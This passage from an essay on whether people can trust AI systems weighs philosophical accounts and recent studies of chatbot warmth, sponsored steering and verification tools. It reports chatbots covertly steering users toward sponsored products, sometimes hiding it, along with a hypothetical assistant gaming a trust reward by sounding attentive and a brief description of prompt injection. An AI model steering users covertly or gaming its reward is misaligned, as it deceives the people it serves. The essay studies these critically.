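Buechner also expects machines to be worse at practical tasks because they lack a self, and this claim is easier to check. He asks whether anyone would trust an agent to make a financial arrangement before a certain date if it couldn't understand the word "now". But banks' computers use a clock to make standing payments on the right day every month, though they may not understand "now" in Buechner's sense.

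Even if all of Buechner's premises are true, they may not rule out trusting a machine. As he states them, the new postulates apply only to A, the one who trusts. When the woman trusts the pharmacy's assistant, she is A, and she has a self. The assistant's lack of a self would show only that it cannot trust her. Buechner also needs the claim that the trustee must have self-trust, which he assumes when he draws his conclusions.

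This may be why Buechner gives two answers to whether it is rational to trust a digital agent. In one passage he says that on the revised model it is never rational, because being a surrogate can't supply self-trust. In his conclusion he says that it is sometimes rational to trust an agent that is a surrogate. The more permissive answer fits his postulates better, because the person who trusts can supply the self-trust and the people behind the machine can supply the responsibility.

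On the original model, Buechner thinks it irrational to trust an artificial agent that isn't a proper surrogate. He also thinks it irrational to trust one in cases that call for understanding a person's conduct from that person's point of view. Suppose a bank's software finds that a customer has made several foolish financial decisions. The customer knows that he made them under pressure at home and at work, and that the pressure has passed. The software judges him on the pattern alone and passes its judgement to other systems, so he can't get a loan. Buechner admits that a person might reach the same judgement. A loan officer who had only the file probably would, and the software might do better if the file mentioned the pressure. The customer has good reason to be wary, but his complaint is that the bank left out relevant information, and that complaint holds whether or not the software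 has a self.

### Trust as reduced supervision

Other accounts avoid these difficulties by requiring less. Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* analyses e-trust, or trust in digital settings. She begins with programs that deal only with other programs, such as buying and selling agents in an online market. These programs have no feelings, and she assumes they are perfectly rational, so their reasons for trusting are easy to state.

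Each program measures another's trustworthiness as a ratio:

trustworthiness = successful actions / all actions performed towards a similar goal

The agent trusts only programs whose ratio is above a threshold, which must be high enough that delegating the task is no riskier than doing it alone. The measure applies to one kind of task, so a program that is trustworthy at collecting data on a user's purchases may be untrustworthy at keeping that data private. A program with no record gets no trust until it produces results, but other programs can still interact with it, as Taddeo says Crusoe and Friday did at first. A buyer doesn't need its own history with a seller, because it can use a record of the seller's dealings with others.

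A buyer that selects a seller on this basis saves effort, because it can let the seller do the job unsupervised. Taddeo defines e-trust as this saving. She calls it a second-order property, meaning a property of the relation between the two agents, here the purchase, rather than a separate relation between them. She argues that if trust were a relation between buyer and seller, anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust him to be a good lawyer or astronaut. This doesn't follow, because the relation can include what the seller is trusted to do. Chen treats trust as a relation with four terms, in which A trusts B to do a particular action for a particular goal. On that account, a buyer can trust the eBay seller to deliver goods without trusting him to practise law.

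Taddeo also offers a formula for the level of trust *y*, given the share *x* of its resources that the trusting agent spends on supervising or replacing the other:

*y* = (1 − 2*x*)³

Full trust is 1 and full distrust is −1. The power can be any odd number, and a higher power represents a friendlier environment. The table shows results for three powers.

| Share of resources spent, *x* | Power 1 | Power 3 | Power 5 |
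| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Taddeo raises the power because supervision is a stronger sign of distrust in a friendly environment, where it is less needed. An agent that spends a quarter of its resources on checking others in a safe place must trust them very little, and the formula gives that result. An agent that spends three quarters should also be deeply distrustful, but the formula makes it less distrustful than the same agent in a dangerous place. The formula therefore works as she intends only for *x* below one half.

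In Taddeo's model, trust in a machine is misplaced if the machine's real success rate at the task is below the threshold. Buechner thought a success record of this kind was insufficient in Jack's case. Taddeo also says that a high rate guarantees good behaviour in future, but this claim is too strong for any system that someone can update.

Taddeo broadens the definition to cover people by dropping the ratio and leaving open how the truster judges trustworthiness. In her example, one bank customer has read reviews, met an employee and had bills paid on time. Another picks a bank without looking into it because he would rather not think about his bills. Both trust their banks. Under this definition, trust still benefits the truster, but the benefit can be very small. If the second customer's bank is bad, he saves the trouble of checking it but still ends up with unpaid bills.

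### Ferrario's account of efficient reliance

Andrea Ferrario has developed this approach for people who use AI. In *Trust does not need to be human* (2020), Ferrario, Loi and Viganò replied to Hatherley that a doctor can trust a medical AI system if one doesn't assume from the start that trust holds only between humans. As Zanotti and colleagues explain this account, the doctor at first merely relies on the system and keeps revising her beliefs about how well it performs. She begins to trust it when she stops collecting information about it and just uses it. If she also believes that this is appropriate, her trust is "reflective" and not just "simple".

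A fuller version appeared in *Minds and Machines* in December 2025. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) begins with what people should expect when they rely on AI. Their reliance should be efficient, based on the system's objective capabilities, and appropriate, which in decision-making means that it suits the performance of the person and the system together. Trust is then a measure of how efficient the reliance is. It is high when a person needs to do little monitoring or is very confident that the system is reliable.

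This account treats trust as a matter of degree, whereas in the 2020 account trust begins when monitoring stops. Ferrario also suggests that trust may matter less between people and machines than many have thought or hoped, and that researchers should concentrate on reliance.

On this account, trust is misplaced when people leave a system unmonitored although its capabilities don't justify doing so. The woman at the pharmacy's website saves effort by not checking the assistant's answers, but if it is often wrong, she will often be misinformed. Ferrario's requirement that a system's objective capabilities should cause the reliance is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust. The woman's reliance would fail this requirement even if the assistant were good, because its capabilities don't cause her to rely on it.

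Monitoring is an imperfect measure of trust because people also stop checking for other reasons. The programmer who pastes in suspect code an hour before a deadline does no monitoring. Taddeo's formula alone would give her the maximum level of trust, but Taddeo's definition excludes her because her choice of the code wasn't based on thinking it trustworthy. Ferrario says that reliance always comes with trust, which makes it harder to exclude her. Researchers who measure trust by monitoring should also ask people why they didn't check.

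### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as unquestioning reliance explains the programmer's case better, because it concerns her state of mind rather than how much she checks. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't wonder on the way up whether it will hold. The programmer still wonders about the code but has no time to check it, so on this account she doesn't trust it.

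Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they can't question everything they depend on. It lets them use things outside themselves almost as they use their own memory. He argues that this also explains why people can feel betrayed by objects. Someone who has made a phone's calendar part of how she runs her life may feel betrayed when it loses an appointment, as she might when her own memory fails. Ryan holds that only full moral agents can betray anyone. The two are probably describing different things, since someone let down by her memory has nobody to blame and can't expect an apology.

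Trust in this sense is misplaced if the rope is frayed or the assistant is often wrong. Nguyen also describes a kind of gullibility in which people make something part of their lives too quickly. A climber can be gullible about a sound rope if she never looked at it before climbing. The hospital pharmacist who checks the assistant every Friday can stop questioning it from Monday to Thursday without being gullible, because he has already decided when he will question it again.

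This account explains especially well why smooth, confident presentation is risky. An assistant that answers immediately and fluently gives the woman fewer occasions to ask whether it is right than one that hesitates or shows its sources.

### Separate concepts of trust for people and machines

Zanotti and colleagues think that accounts of trustworthy AI are not useful if they consider only performance or if they require motives. They propose treating trust between people and trust in AI as two concepts with a shared core, so goodwill can matter to trust between people without being a condition of trust in AI. They want the concept for AI to capture the ethical choices and values involved in how people design and use a system.

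Trust in a machine can be misplaced even when the machine is accurate. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant is right about every drug interaction, but its designers set it to recommend the pharmacy's own expensive painkiller whenever a cheaper one would do. A customer can safely rely on it to check interactions, but she would be wrong to trust its advice on what to buy. Testing its answers about interactions wouldn't reveal the problem.

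The proposal explains why the European guidelines list fairness and privacy beside technical safety. But because it makes values part of trustworthiness, people who disagree about values will also disagree about which systems are trustworthy. A relaxed data-sharing policy might make an assistant less trustworthy to one customer but not to another. Splitting the concept also doesn't settle the argument with Ryan. He could accept the second concept and still say that calling it trust is misleading.

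### Engineering agents to respond to trust

Chen responds to the critics by trying to build some of what machines lack. He takes seriously the objection that estimating a probability isn't trusting. He replies, in part, that people have become so vulnerable to AI systems in driving, medicine and lending that "mere reliance" no longer describes their position well. He concedes that vulnerability can't be sufficient for trust, because people are vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them.

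Chen therefore adds an argument from intentionality, the property of being about or directed at something. Human beliefs have it in their own right, whereas AI systems may derive it from the people who design and use them for a purpose. Chen thinks this could help to justify normative expectations of AI. But derived intentionality doesn't make an AI assistant responsible for anything, even though it distinguishes the assistant from a tornado. A street map also has derived intentionality, because someone drew it to represent a city, and nobody expects a map to care whether a traveller gets lost.

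The practical part of Chen's proposal concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to do whatever earns it a higher score. He proposes designing the rule that assigns the score, called the reward function, so that it encourages agents to respond to trust. For instance, a pharmacy could reward its AI assistant for checking a drug interaction twice when a customer says she is about to take the tablet.

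Barbara Grosz and her colleagues had earlier tried something comparable, giving agents a "social consciousness" factor for how much an agent gained from being a "good guy". Buechner objects that this is meaningless, because an agent without a self can't understand a gain as its own. But a score can change what an agent does even if the agent doesn't understand it. If the training worked, the assistant would answer more carefully when customers were depending on its answers.

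Trust in such an agent would be misplaced if the agent had learned something else from the score. Suppose the pharmacy measures responsiveness by asking customers whether they felt looked after. The assistant could then score well by sounding attentive, without checking anything. It would look more trustworthy than an assistant without this training but be no more accurate.

### Whether these accounts only rename reliance

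Critics can say that the less demanding accounts use the word "trust" for something that isn't trust. Pepijn Al argues in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that trust has a specific function that is absent when people deal with AI. If so, relying on a system without monitoring it is only confident reliance. Buechner would agree, since he holds that any adequate model of trust must include normative concepts. Hatherley's example of a burglar also seems to support the critics. The burglar may count on the homeowner to leave at nine without ever wondering whether she will. He relies on her unquestioningly, but few people would say that he trusts her.

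One reply is that people merely rely on things they can predict, but need trust when they can't predict what something will do. *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* connects the view that people can only rely on artificial agents, not trust them, with treating predictability as an absolute value. Chat assistants are less predictable than bathroom scales, but unpredictability alone doesn't turn reliance into trust. The weather is unpredictable too, and a walker who goes out without a coat is taking a chance on it, not trusting it.

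A better reply is that the accounts capture a difference that the word "reliance" misses. The hospital pharmacist and the woman both rely on the assistant, but he keeps checking it, while she never asks whether it is right. Likewise, a man who reads his partner's messages every night to make sure that she is faithful may be relying on her fidelity, but he doesn't trust her. Ferrario points out that philosophers including Baier have long contrasted trust with monitoring, so this feature of the newer accounts was not invented to suit machines.

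This reply justifies the word "trust" for one part of what people mean by it. It doesn't give the woman anyone to resent or make the assistant answerable to her. Donati takes a middle position in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, rejecting "genuine" trust as a framework for AI but arguing that people's dealings with AI go beyond the reliance they place in inanimate objects. Calling the woman's attitude "unmonitored reliance" instead loses little, provided that one still asks whether the assistant deserves to go unmonitored. But her attitude and the pharmacist's aren't the same just because neither involves goodwill.

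## The view that trust belongs to the organisation behind the machine

If the pharmacy's assistant gives the woman a bad answer about ibuprofen, complaining to the assistant is no use, but she can complain to the pharmacy. Some writers conclude that her trust properly belonged to the pharmacy all along. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued for a version of this view in a talk he published in December 2023. He expanded it in a 2025 conference speech, which the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published that June.

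### Schneier's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. People trust in two ways. Interpersonal trust rests on someone's character and intentions. Social trust rests on reliable, predictable behaviour, which laws and security technologies enforce.
2. Because the word "trust" covers both, people often treat companies as friends when they are really services.
3. AI that converses will make this mistake much easier.
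4. The companies that control the AI can profit from the mistake, and they will.
5. Markets won't stop them, so governments should pass laws that bind the companies.

Schneier illustrates the first step with a parcel. Someone can ask a friend to take it across town, knowing what the friend is like, or pay the post office without knowing anything about the person who will carry it. Similarly, he doesn't know his Uber driver, but the company tracks and rates them both, so neither expects the other to cheat. Only social trust works on a large scale. In the 2023 talk he also warned that it has to run on rules, which can build in prejudice and ignore a person's circumstances.

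Schneier explains the third step by saying that people expect a thing to be the same inside as it is on the surface. This is true of human beings, but less true of a company, which people sometimes mistake for its friendly spokesperson, and even less true of a chat assistant, which talks like a person but is a system that a company runs. He calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while also secretly working for their owners. An assistant might recommend a hotel because it is the best deal or because the hotel paid a commission, and the conversation would help to hide the real reason.

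Survey results fit this prediction. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) surveys in 70 countries, found that 55% of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust AI companies. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that respondents also rated AI companies below traditional corporations, so a general dislike of big business probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

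The two questions were different, though. As CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains, people rated how much they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and how much they trusted AI companies to do what is right. Someone could consistently believe that a company treats its customers well and everyone else badly. But a person who trusts a chatbot because it seems to act in her interests, while distrusting the company that decides whose interests it serves, is making the mistake that Schneier describes.

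Schneier also claims that companies give AI a human-like interface because they want people to make this mistake. He offers no evidence of what they want, and a conversational interface has the innocent use of letting people ask for things in ordinary words. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, share his suspicion and suggest thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose aims the deploying organisation sets. Yet they observe that many companies seem reluctant to give their chatbots faces, and suggest that people confide more when no face is looking at them. If having a face and lacking one both count as signs of manipulation, neither is much evidence of it. Schneier can drop the claim about motive, because a company can profit from a mistake it never meant to cause.

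He concludes by calling for laws on transparency, safety and security, with penalties large enough to change how companies behave. In 2023 he also suggested fiduciary duties like those of doctors, lawyers and accountants, who must by law act in their clients' best interests. He wants universities, non-profits or governments to build public models as a counterweight to corporate AI.

He accuses lawmakers, including the European Union's, of trying to regulate AI and not the people behind it. This is unfair to at least part of the EU's AI Act, which requires chatbot *providers* to disclose that their product uses AI (*Manipulation and the AI Act*, 2025). The paper argues that this disclosure may deepen trust. In some studies it reviews, people were more distrustful when they knew that advice came from an algorithm, but in others they were more likely to follow it.

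### A different category error

Ryan and Schneier both accuse people of a category error, but Ryan means trusting a machine at all, while Schneier means giving a service the kind of trust that suits a friend. Schneier thinks the woman can coherently trust the pharmacy's assistant as she trusts the post office, and that she would be right to do so if enforced rules made the pharmacy keep it reliable. Without such rules, her trust would be misplaced even if the assistant never used her first name.

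Ryan could answer that social trust is just reliance. Schneier's confidence in his Uber driver is much like that of the customers in Baier's example of the poisoned shop, and Baier does not count the customers' confidence as trust.

Ryan also accepts that people can trust organisations in the full sense, whereas Schneier says corporations are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with". So on Schneier's account, people depend less on the company than on the rules that restrain it. He says this explicitly about restaurants, where he trusts the health codes rather than the cooks.

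*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes related accounts in which people trust a whole arrangement of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms. These accounts also explain why someone who has experienced surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust an AI system even if it complies with every formal principle.

### Evidence of competence and alignment

Schneier says little about how to tell whether a particular company and its assistant deserve trust, which is the subject of *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024). All six researchers worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they were writing about their own industry. They argue that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and that to deserve that trust each must be competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. The table gives their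 conditions, with an example of how each can fail.

| | Competence | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do. It fails if it gives plausible but false financial advice to someone who can't check it. | It fits the user's values and interests. It fails if it learned medicine from a forum of non-experts and gives compelling but unsafe advice. |
| Developer | It can build an assistant that works and is safe. It fails if it builds a companion for lonely people without finding out what they need. | It has the motives and commitments to serve users. It fails if it designs a travel assistant to favour airlines and hotels that have paid. |

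It isn't always easy to tell incompetence from misalignment, and the assistant that learned from the forum could equally be called incompetent. The accurate assistant that pushes the pharmacy's own painkiller is a clearer case of misalignment. To find the problem, someone would have to examine what the pharmacy had asked for.

Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and governance by third parties. For design, developers should study how people respond to an assistant as well as what it can do. Such studies might show that a friendly manner is sometimes useful, for example when it helps a tutor encourage children to practise calculus without giving them false beliefs about its competence.

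Testing the design can't cover everything. People will use assistants in ways nobody foresaw, and assistants will have to deal with each other, for example when two of them try to book the same concert tickets. Assistants will also hold a lot of private information. Manzini and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish how they test for risks, to employ internal testers who are independent of the people building the assistant, and to make claims precise enough that others could disprove them.

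But companies have betrayed customers' trust before, as tobacco companies did over the risks of smoking and Volkswagen did over emissions. AI developers have commercial aims that can conflict with users' interests, and may have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. So Manzini and colleagues also want auditors, standards bodies and regulators to check what developers say, and users to have a way to seek redress.

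The woman will never read an audit, and Manzini and colleagues recognise that such documents are often meant for regulators and experts and that someone has to communicate them well to the public. They call the evidence a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof, because the systems are complex and opaque. They also hold that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. Bryson similarly wanted accountability to replace trust, but Manzini and colleagues think some uncertainty will always remain.

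### The reply to the charge of category error

Manzini and colleagues concede to Ryan that it may be a category error to trust an AI system for its supposed motives, and that a system cannot truly betray anyone. But they think the concept of trust still applies, partly because AI systems are too unpredictable for mere reliance. This is their weakest point, because the weather is also unpredictable and the concept of trust does not apply to it.

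They also point out that people often know they are dealing with a machine and still feel that they trust it. This shows that people have an attitude of trust towards machines, but not that the attitude fits its object, just as people can fear for a character in a film while knowing that she doesn't exist. The attitude is still worth studying, because people who have it can be exploited.

Their best reply is that people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or tested it. Ryan already accepts trust in designers, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the derived attitude trust in the machine.

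### Users often cannot tell whom an assistant serves

If trust belongs to an organisation, people need to know whose interests the assistant serves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told a chatbot to steer people towards these books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top.

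Most participants couldn't tell from the conversation that the chatbot was working for a sponsor. Only 22.3% of those it steered reported noticing any bias, and the figure fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was instructed to hide the steering. The stakes were low, and a sponsored book picked at random may suit a reader as well as any other.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that its rival Anthropic has promised to keep ads and advertisers' influence out of conversations with its assistant, Claude. A user can't tell from the wording of an answer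 which policy applies, so she has to look at what the company has promised, which supports the view that trust belongs to the organisation.

But companies can change their policies. Forbes India's *OpenAI’s ad turn* recalls that in May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued that ads risk making a company's incentives diverge from its users'. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was testing ads that let people start a labelled conversation with a business's own agent inside ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps these conversations separate from ChatGPT's independent answers, but someone who trusts ChatGPT may extend that trust to the advertiser's agent.

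An artificial agent may also serve the interests of an operator, a business that builds its service on another company's model. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to. The paper also found that a short request from the user could sharply reduce such recommendations, though users would probably not think to make one unless they already suspected something.

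Schneier's fiduciary duties offer a better reply. A patient can't tell whether a drug company has influenced her doctor's prescription either. She relies on rules that require the doctor to put her interests first, and on other people to enforce them. Social trust exists for cases where individuals can't check for themselves.

But someone has to be able to detect a breach, and Salvi and colleagues note that auditing these systems is hard without access to their objectives and logs. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that the American senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. Such a rule would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can see a labelled ad much more easily than a slant in an answer.

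### Conduct that the developer did not intend

A company can be honest and careful and still run an assistant that does something nobody there wanted. Manzini and colleagues note that AI systems can depart from their developers' intentions because they learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Outsiders can also interfere with them. In the 2025 version of his argument, Schneier gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts commands into material that a system reads. The system can't distinguish these commands from legitimate data, so the pharmacy's assistant could be working for a fraudster while everyone at the pharmacy believed it was working for their customers.

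Schneier replies that some human is always responsible for what an AI system does, even if no human decided on it, though he allows that this may change. We already hold people responsible for things they did not intend. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite he neither wanted nor expected. If companies had to pay for their assistants' mistakes, they would have a strong reason to test the assistants and make them secure.

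Like Bryson's accountability, this settles who should answer for the harm but doesn't help the woman decide beforehand. The pharmacy's honesty is a reason to trust its assistant only as far as the pharmacy controls what the assistant does. The same limit applies to Buechner's idea that the assistant stands in for the institution's staff. Manzini and colleagues are therefore right to assess the assistant separately from its developer.

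There may also be more than one organisation to trust, which Manzini and colleagues call the problem of "many hands". The developer of the underlying model controls it but can't anticipate every use, while the company that deploys it knows the use but may not have access to the model. The pharmacy may not have known that its provider's update to the assistant was faulty, and the provider may not have known that customers were asking about ibuprofen. If each could blame the other, the woman would have nobody to hold to account. One solution would be a law that made the pharmacy answer to her and let it recover its costs from the provider. The pharmacy would then have good reason to test each update before releasing it to customers.

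## Do people trust machines or only rely on them?

A law could make the pharmacy responsible for its assistant's mistakes whatever the woman thinks of the assistant, but the main positions on trust in machines disagree about what she thinks. Ryan would say that she attributes goodwill or responsibility to it. Nguyen and Ferrario would say only that she has stopped questioning or monitoring it, and Schneier would say that she has mistaken a service for a friend. Any of these could be true of a woman who takes a tablet on the assistant's word, so researchers would need to know more about her to tell which is right.

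The table lists four things they could measure and, for each, the accounts of trust under which it would be a sign that she trusts the assistant.

| Measure | What it would look like | Accounts on which it suggests trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | She rates the answer about ibuprofen as credible | Rational account |
| Not checking | She takes the tablet without reading the leaflet | Taddeo's and Ferrario's; Nguyen's if she also has no doubts |
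| Ascribed motive | She says the assistant cares about her | Affective account, if this is why she relies on it |
| Reaction to failure | She feels betrayed and blames the assistant | Holton's and Walker's |

People believe their bathroom scales without checking them, so the fact that they do the same with AI systems can't settle the dispute with Ryan. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) note that people may feel grateful to those who honour their trust and betrayed by those who break it. Paaßen and colleagues question what it would mean to feel betrayed by a car. Owners talk to their cars and grow fond of them, but they know that a car isn't a person. With AI systems that speak our language, Paaßen and colleagues think the difference between a person and a machine is getting harder to see.

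### Masotti's Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap

Masotti explains how someone could come to think that a machine means well. He calls the problem the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who show compassion or guilt usually feel it, and the feeling affects what they do next.
2. It is therefore reasonable to treat these displays as evidence that a person is trustworthy.
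3. People make the same inference when a machine produces the same displays.
4. In a machine, the display has no such connection with later conduct.
5. The inference therefore leads people to trust machines that they have no good reason to trust.

Compassion is evidence of how someone will act because it includes a motive to relieve another person's suffering. Guilt is evidence because it hurts, which gives people a reason not to repeat what they did. If a friend who had gossiped about you apologised in a flat voice with a calm face, you would probably doubt both the apology and her promise not to do it again. Masotti cites a 2006 study by Hareli and Eisikovits in which apologies were more likely to win forgiveness if they conveyed guilt. This evidence is limited to the matter at hand, so a friend's guilt about gossiping doesn't show that she is reliable in other ways.

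People can fake both emotions. Masotti replies that such manipulators are the exception. If most displays of compassion were fake, nobody would base their trust on them.

Masotti gives two cases of the inference going wrong. In the first, Alan is struggling with his mental health and confides in FriendGPT, a chatbot with a digital face. It says that hearing about his troubles hurts, promises to be there when he needs it, and smiles reassuringly. Alan starts to trust it to keep supporting him. In the second, Jason tells his digital companion, Sandra, that something she said deeply offended him. She says that she feels horrible and won't do it again, and her avatar presses its lips together and lowers its head. Jason forgives her and expects her to do better. These responses would have been decent evidence from a person, but Masotti thinks they are no evidence at all from FriendGPT or Sandra.

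That is a little too strong, because a chatbot's apology for an insult usually remains available to it for the rest of the conversation, which may make it less likely to repeat the insult during that time. But Jason expects Sandra to have changed for good, and nothing about the apology makes that likely. Alan's expectation is even less secure, because the company that owns FriendGPT could alter FriendGPT or shut it down, whatever it has promised.

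The gap is also a problem for those who want AI only to be reliable. Dorsch and Deroy would say that Alan needs a chatbot that supports him, not one that cares. Suppose FriendGPT does support him for years. Masotti points out that finding someone trustworthy gives people some reason to think them reliable too, so Alan's mistake about FriendGPT's compassion also leads him to judge it reliable. Masotti calls this judgement misplaced as well, but "unfounded" would be a better word because the judgement is true here, like the woman's opinion of the pharmacy's assistant before the faulty update.

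### Politeness to computers

The third step, that people extend the inference to machines, is a psychological claim with a history that goes back well before chatbots. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues studied how people respond socially to computers. People often soften criticism to spare others' feelings. Masotti recounts that researchers found people were also overly polite when giving a computer feedback on its performance, even if they explicitly denied that computers have feelings. Nass and his colleagues took such responses to be automatic reactions to simple cues, which didn't require people to believe anything odd about the machine.

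Masotti calls this implicit anthropomorphism. Explicit anthropomorphism is what people report when asked. In a 2023 study by Colombatto and Fleming, for example, 67% of participants thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. Masotti treats the two kinds as equally relevant because either can lead people to trust a machine.

The difference between how people treat a machine and what they believe about it matters to whether they trust it or only rely on it. If people can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings, they can presumably also warm to a caring assistant without believing that it cares. Someone who does this has a habit she might reject if she thought about it. It is hard to say that she credits the assistant with goodwill, so Ryan's diagnosis would fit her behaviour but not her beliefs.

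Politeness is also weak evidence of trust. Masotti himself notes that some people may be polite to a chatbot because they expect politeness to get them better answers, and people are often polite to strangers they don't trust.

### A health assistant that gave false answers

A recent experiment comes closer to the pharmacy case. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people online that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, written in either a highly conversational style or a much less conversational one. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Participants then rated how credible the assistant was.

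People trusted the conversational version more. The result shows that style can raise belief in a false medical claim, but McVerry's account doesn't include the size of the effect.

According to Liao and Sundar, the conversational style increased trust by making participants less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic". This is a common rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The finding gives Masotti some support, because the assistant's manner of speaking affected how people thought of it. But the style seems to have removed a reason for doubt rather than persuaded people that the assistant cared about them. Sundar adds that such replies seem tailored to the user's question. Between people, that is often a sign of competence, since a pharmacist who addresses the details of your case has probably understood it. Participants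 may have believed the claim about ginger because the assistant seemed clever, without considering whether it was kind.

Participants also saw one of four arrangements for checking the answer:

- no means of checking;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a button that they could click to see whether evidence supported the answer;
- a button that they had to click before going on.

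The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, including those who had to click it. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. They may have been more suspicious from the start, but that can't explain the fall among people who had no choice.

The experiment measured belief. Someone who believes a false claim about ginger relies on the assistant too much, whichever philosopher is right about trust. Ryan would describe the result as unfounded reliance, and the ratings are consistent with that description.

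### Warmth without less checking

Measuring whether people check a machine's answers provides information that a credibility rating does not. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was correct half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

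Half of the design concerned warmth. The researchers had a second, warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers without changing the facts, adding praise for the question at the start, some emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, which is also above the midpoint.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (coefficient 0.72, p = .030). When it was right, the coefficient was nearly as large (0.66) but just short of statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than especially likely to accept its errors. The evidence is not strong either way, since the effect was also not significant across all six answers together (p = .077). Warmth also did not significantly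 reduce the number of questions people got right.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Of the participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and the chatbot they used made little difference. People with more general trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit other sources. This is what we would expect from Ferrario's account, but Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the task, so the experience of checking may have influenced what people reported.

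The chatbot's warm manner probably made participants more likely to agree with it but didn't make them monitor it less, so whether it raised trust depends on which of these we count as trust. A participant could check three websites, find that they disagreed, and then side with the chatbot because it had been nice about her question.

### Human-like design and the trust game

Other researchers have found that humanlike design has no overall effect on trust. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with an AI system in their own language about everyday things such as food. All four researchers did the work at Google Research, and Google sells chatbots, but they published a study design that could have embarrassed the company.

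One study varied a chatbot's design and its sociability. The chatbot had either a robot symbol and an even, neutral delivery, or a human symbol, a first name, informal language and replies that arrived at varying speeds. Sociability meant how much warmth and empathy it showed and whether it tried to build a relationship. People rated the version with both the human-like design and high sociability as more human, by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it.

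Making a chatbot more human-like did not make participants trust it more. They played a trust game with it for real rewards, in which one player decides how much to hand over and the other then decides how much to give back. The difference between the most and least human-like versions was practically zero (d = 0.002, where 0.2 counts as a small effect), and a further test ruled out even a small effect. Ratings of the chatbot's competence didn't change either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people trust a human-like system more only if they also think it is capable and shares their goals.

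This is a better test of Masotti's third step than a credibility rating, because what a player expects to get back depends on how she thinks the other player will treat her. If a show of empathy had made people think the chatbot meant well, they should have handed over more, but on average they didn't. However, the conversations lasted only a few minutes and nobody was in trouble, whereas Masotti's Alan is in distress when FriendGPT says it feels for him. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for medical advice or emotional support.

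The results also differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like features raised the trust people reported. In Japan, reported trust fell when the chatbot had the human-like design without the extra sociability. Each group had only about a hundred people, so these differences are leads for further research. They do fit a point Masotti makes about his own theory, that a show of enthusiasm may make American users more trusting but not Japanese users, who don't take it as a sign of trustworthiness. If people learn what a display means from those around them, the same chatbot should win trust in one place and lose it in another.

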